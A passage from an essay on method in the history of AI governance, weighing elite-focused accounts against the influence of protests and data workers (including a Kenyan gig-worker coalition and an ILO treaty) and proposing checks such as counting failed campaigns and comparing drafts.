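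Researchers who study only elites also cannot discover that anyone else mattered. For example, Ahmed and colleagues left "AI ethics" researchers out of their history of the AI safety community, so we cannot learn from it how much those researchers influenced governments.

The objection has limits, because making something possible is different from causing it. Factory workers in Taiwan make the chips that every frontier model needs, and nobody thinks they caused the Seoul commitments. Data workers' labour helped make some promises practical, but no available record shows that their demands led a developer to sign one. It seems fairest to study elites to explain the decision, and to ask separately where the options came from and who pushed for different ones.

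### Giving protests too much credit

Sympathy for people missing from the record can lead to the opposite mistake, overstating their influence. The Kenyan coalition held a press conference ten days before the ILO adopted a treaty that met some of its demands, but that left almost no time to affect the text. The ILO had put the subject on its agenda in 2023, and delegates had agreed the treaty's basic definitions and scope in June 2025. Earlier organising may well have mattered. Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, said platform workers had been fighting exploitation for over a decade. Evidence that their organising influenced the treaty would have to come from those years, when few reporters were covering it.

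This mistake is easy to make because protests are designed to be noticed. Journalists photograph the crowd outside a summit, but not the official inside who has spent months arguing for the same thing. Campaigners also need to tell supporters their efforts worked, and a politician may prefer to say he listened to the public than that he gave in to a lobbyist.

### Checks a historian could make

A historian can start by looking for campaigns that failed. Suppose she finds ten protests after which a company gave way and 30 similar protests that achieved nothing, a success rate of 25%. She also finds that companies changed course in 15 of 60 comparable disputes without a protest, which is also 25%. In this invented example, the protests made no visible difference, but she would have thought they did if she had studied only the successes.

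Failed efforts are harder to find because few people write books about them. A researcher should therefore build her list from sources created before the outcome was known, such as petition sites, union minutes and requests for meetings. The list should include the protest over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as well as the one over Project Maven. It should also include failed proposals by elites, such as Sam Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency, because leaving them out would hold outsiders to a stricter standard than insiders.

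She can also compare drafts. If a union's wording first appears in the draft that followed its meeting with officials, and no one else had proposed it, the union probably deserves some credit. For the ILO treaty, this would mean comparing the proposals of 2023 with the texts of 2025 and 2026. Because legislatures often publish amendments but companies seldom publish early versions of their safety frameworks, outside influence will be easier to detect in laws than in voluntary pledges, and she should not assume it was absent from the pledges.

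Analysts of discourse can test whether their findings depend on the texts they chose by repeating the coding on a different set. Pérez-Urbina's codes would work on transcripts of interviews with Hassabis, and he suggests including podcasts and short posts in future work. The Swedish study could add parliamentary speeches and union newsletters. If academics still led the debate in this wider set, the study's finding would be much stronger.

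Finally, someone has to collect testimony before it is lost. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which published Mathenge's documentary, lets data workers publish their own accounts. Archives could go further by accepting contracts, messages and interviews from workers and company staff, and keeping them closed for an agreed number of years. Donors would still be bound by any non-disclosure agreements and would need legal advice first. But Grace's account would be easier to check if her colleagues could record what they heard in April 2026 while they still remember it, without risking their next job.
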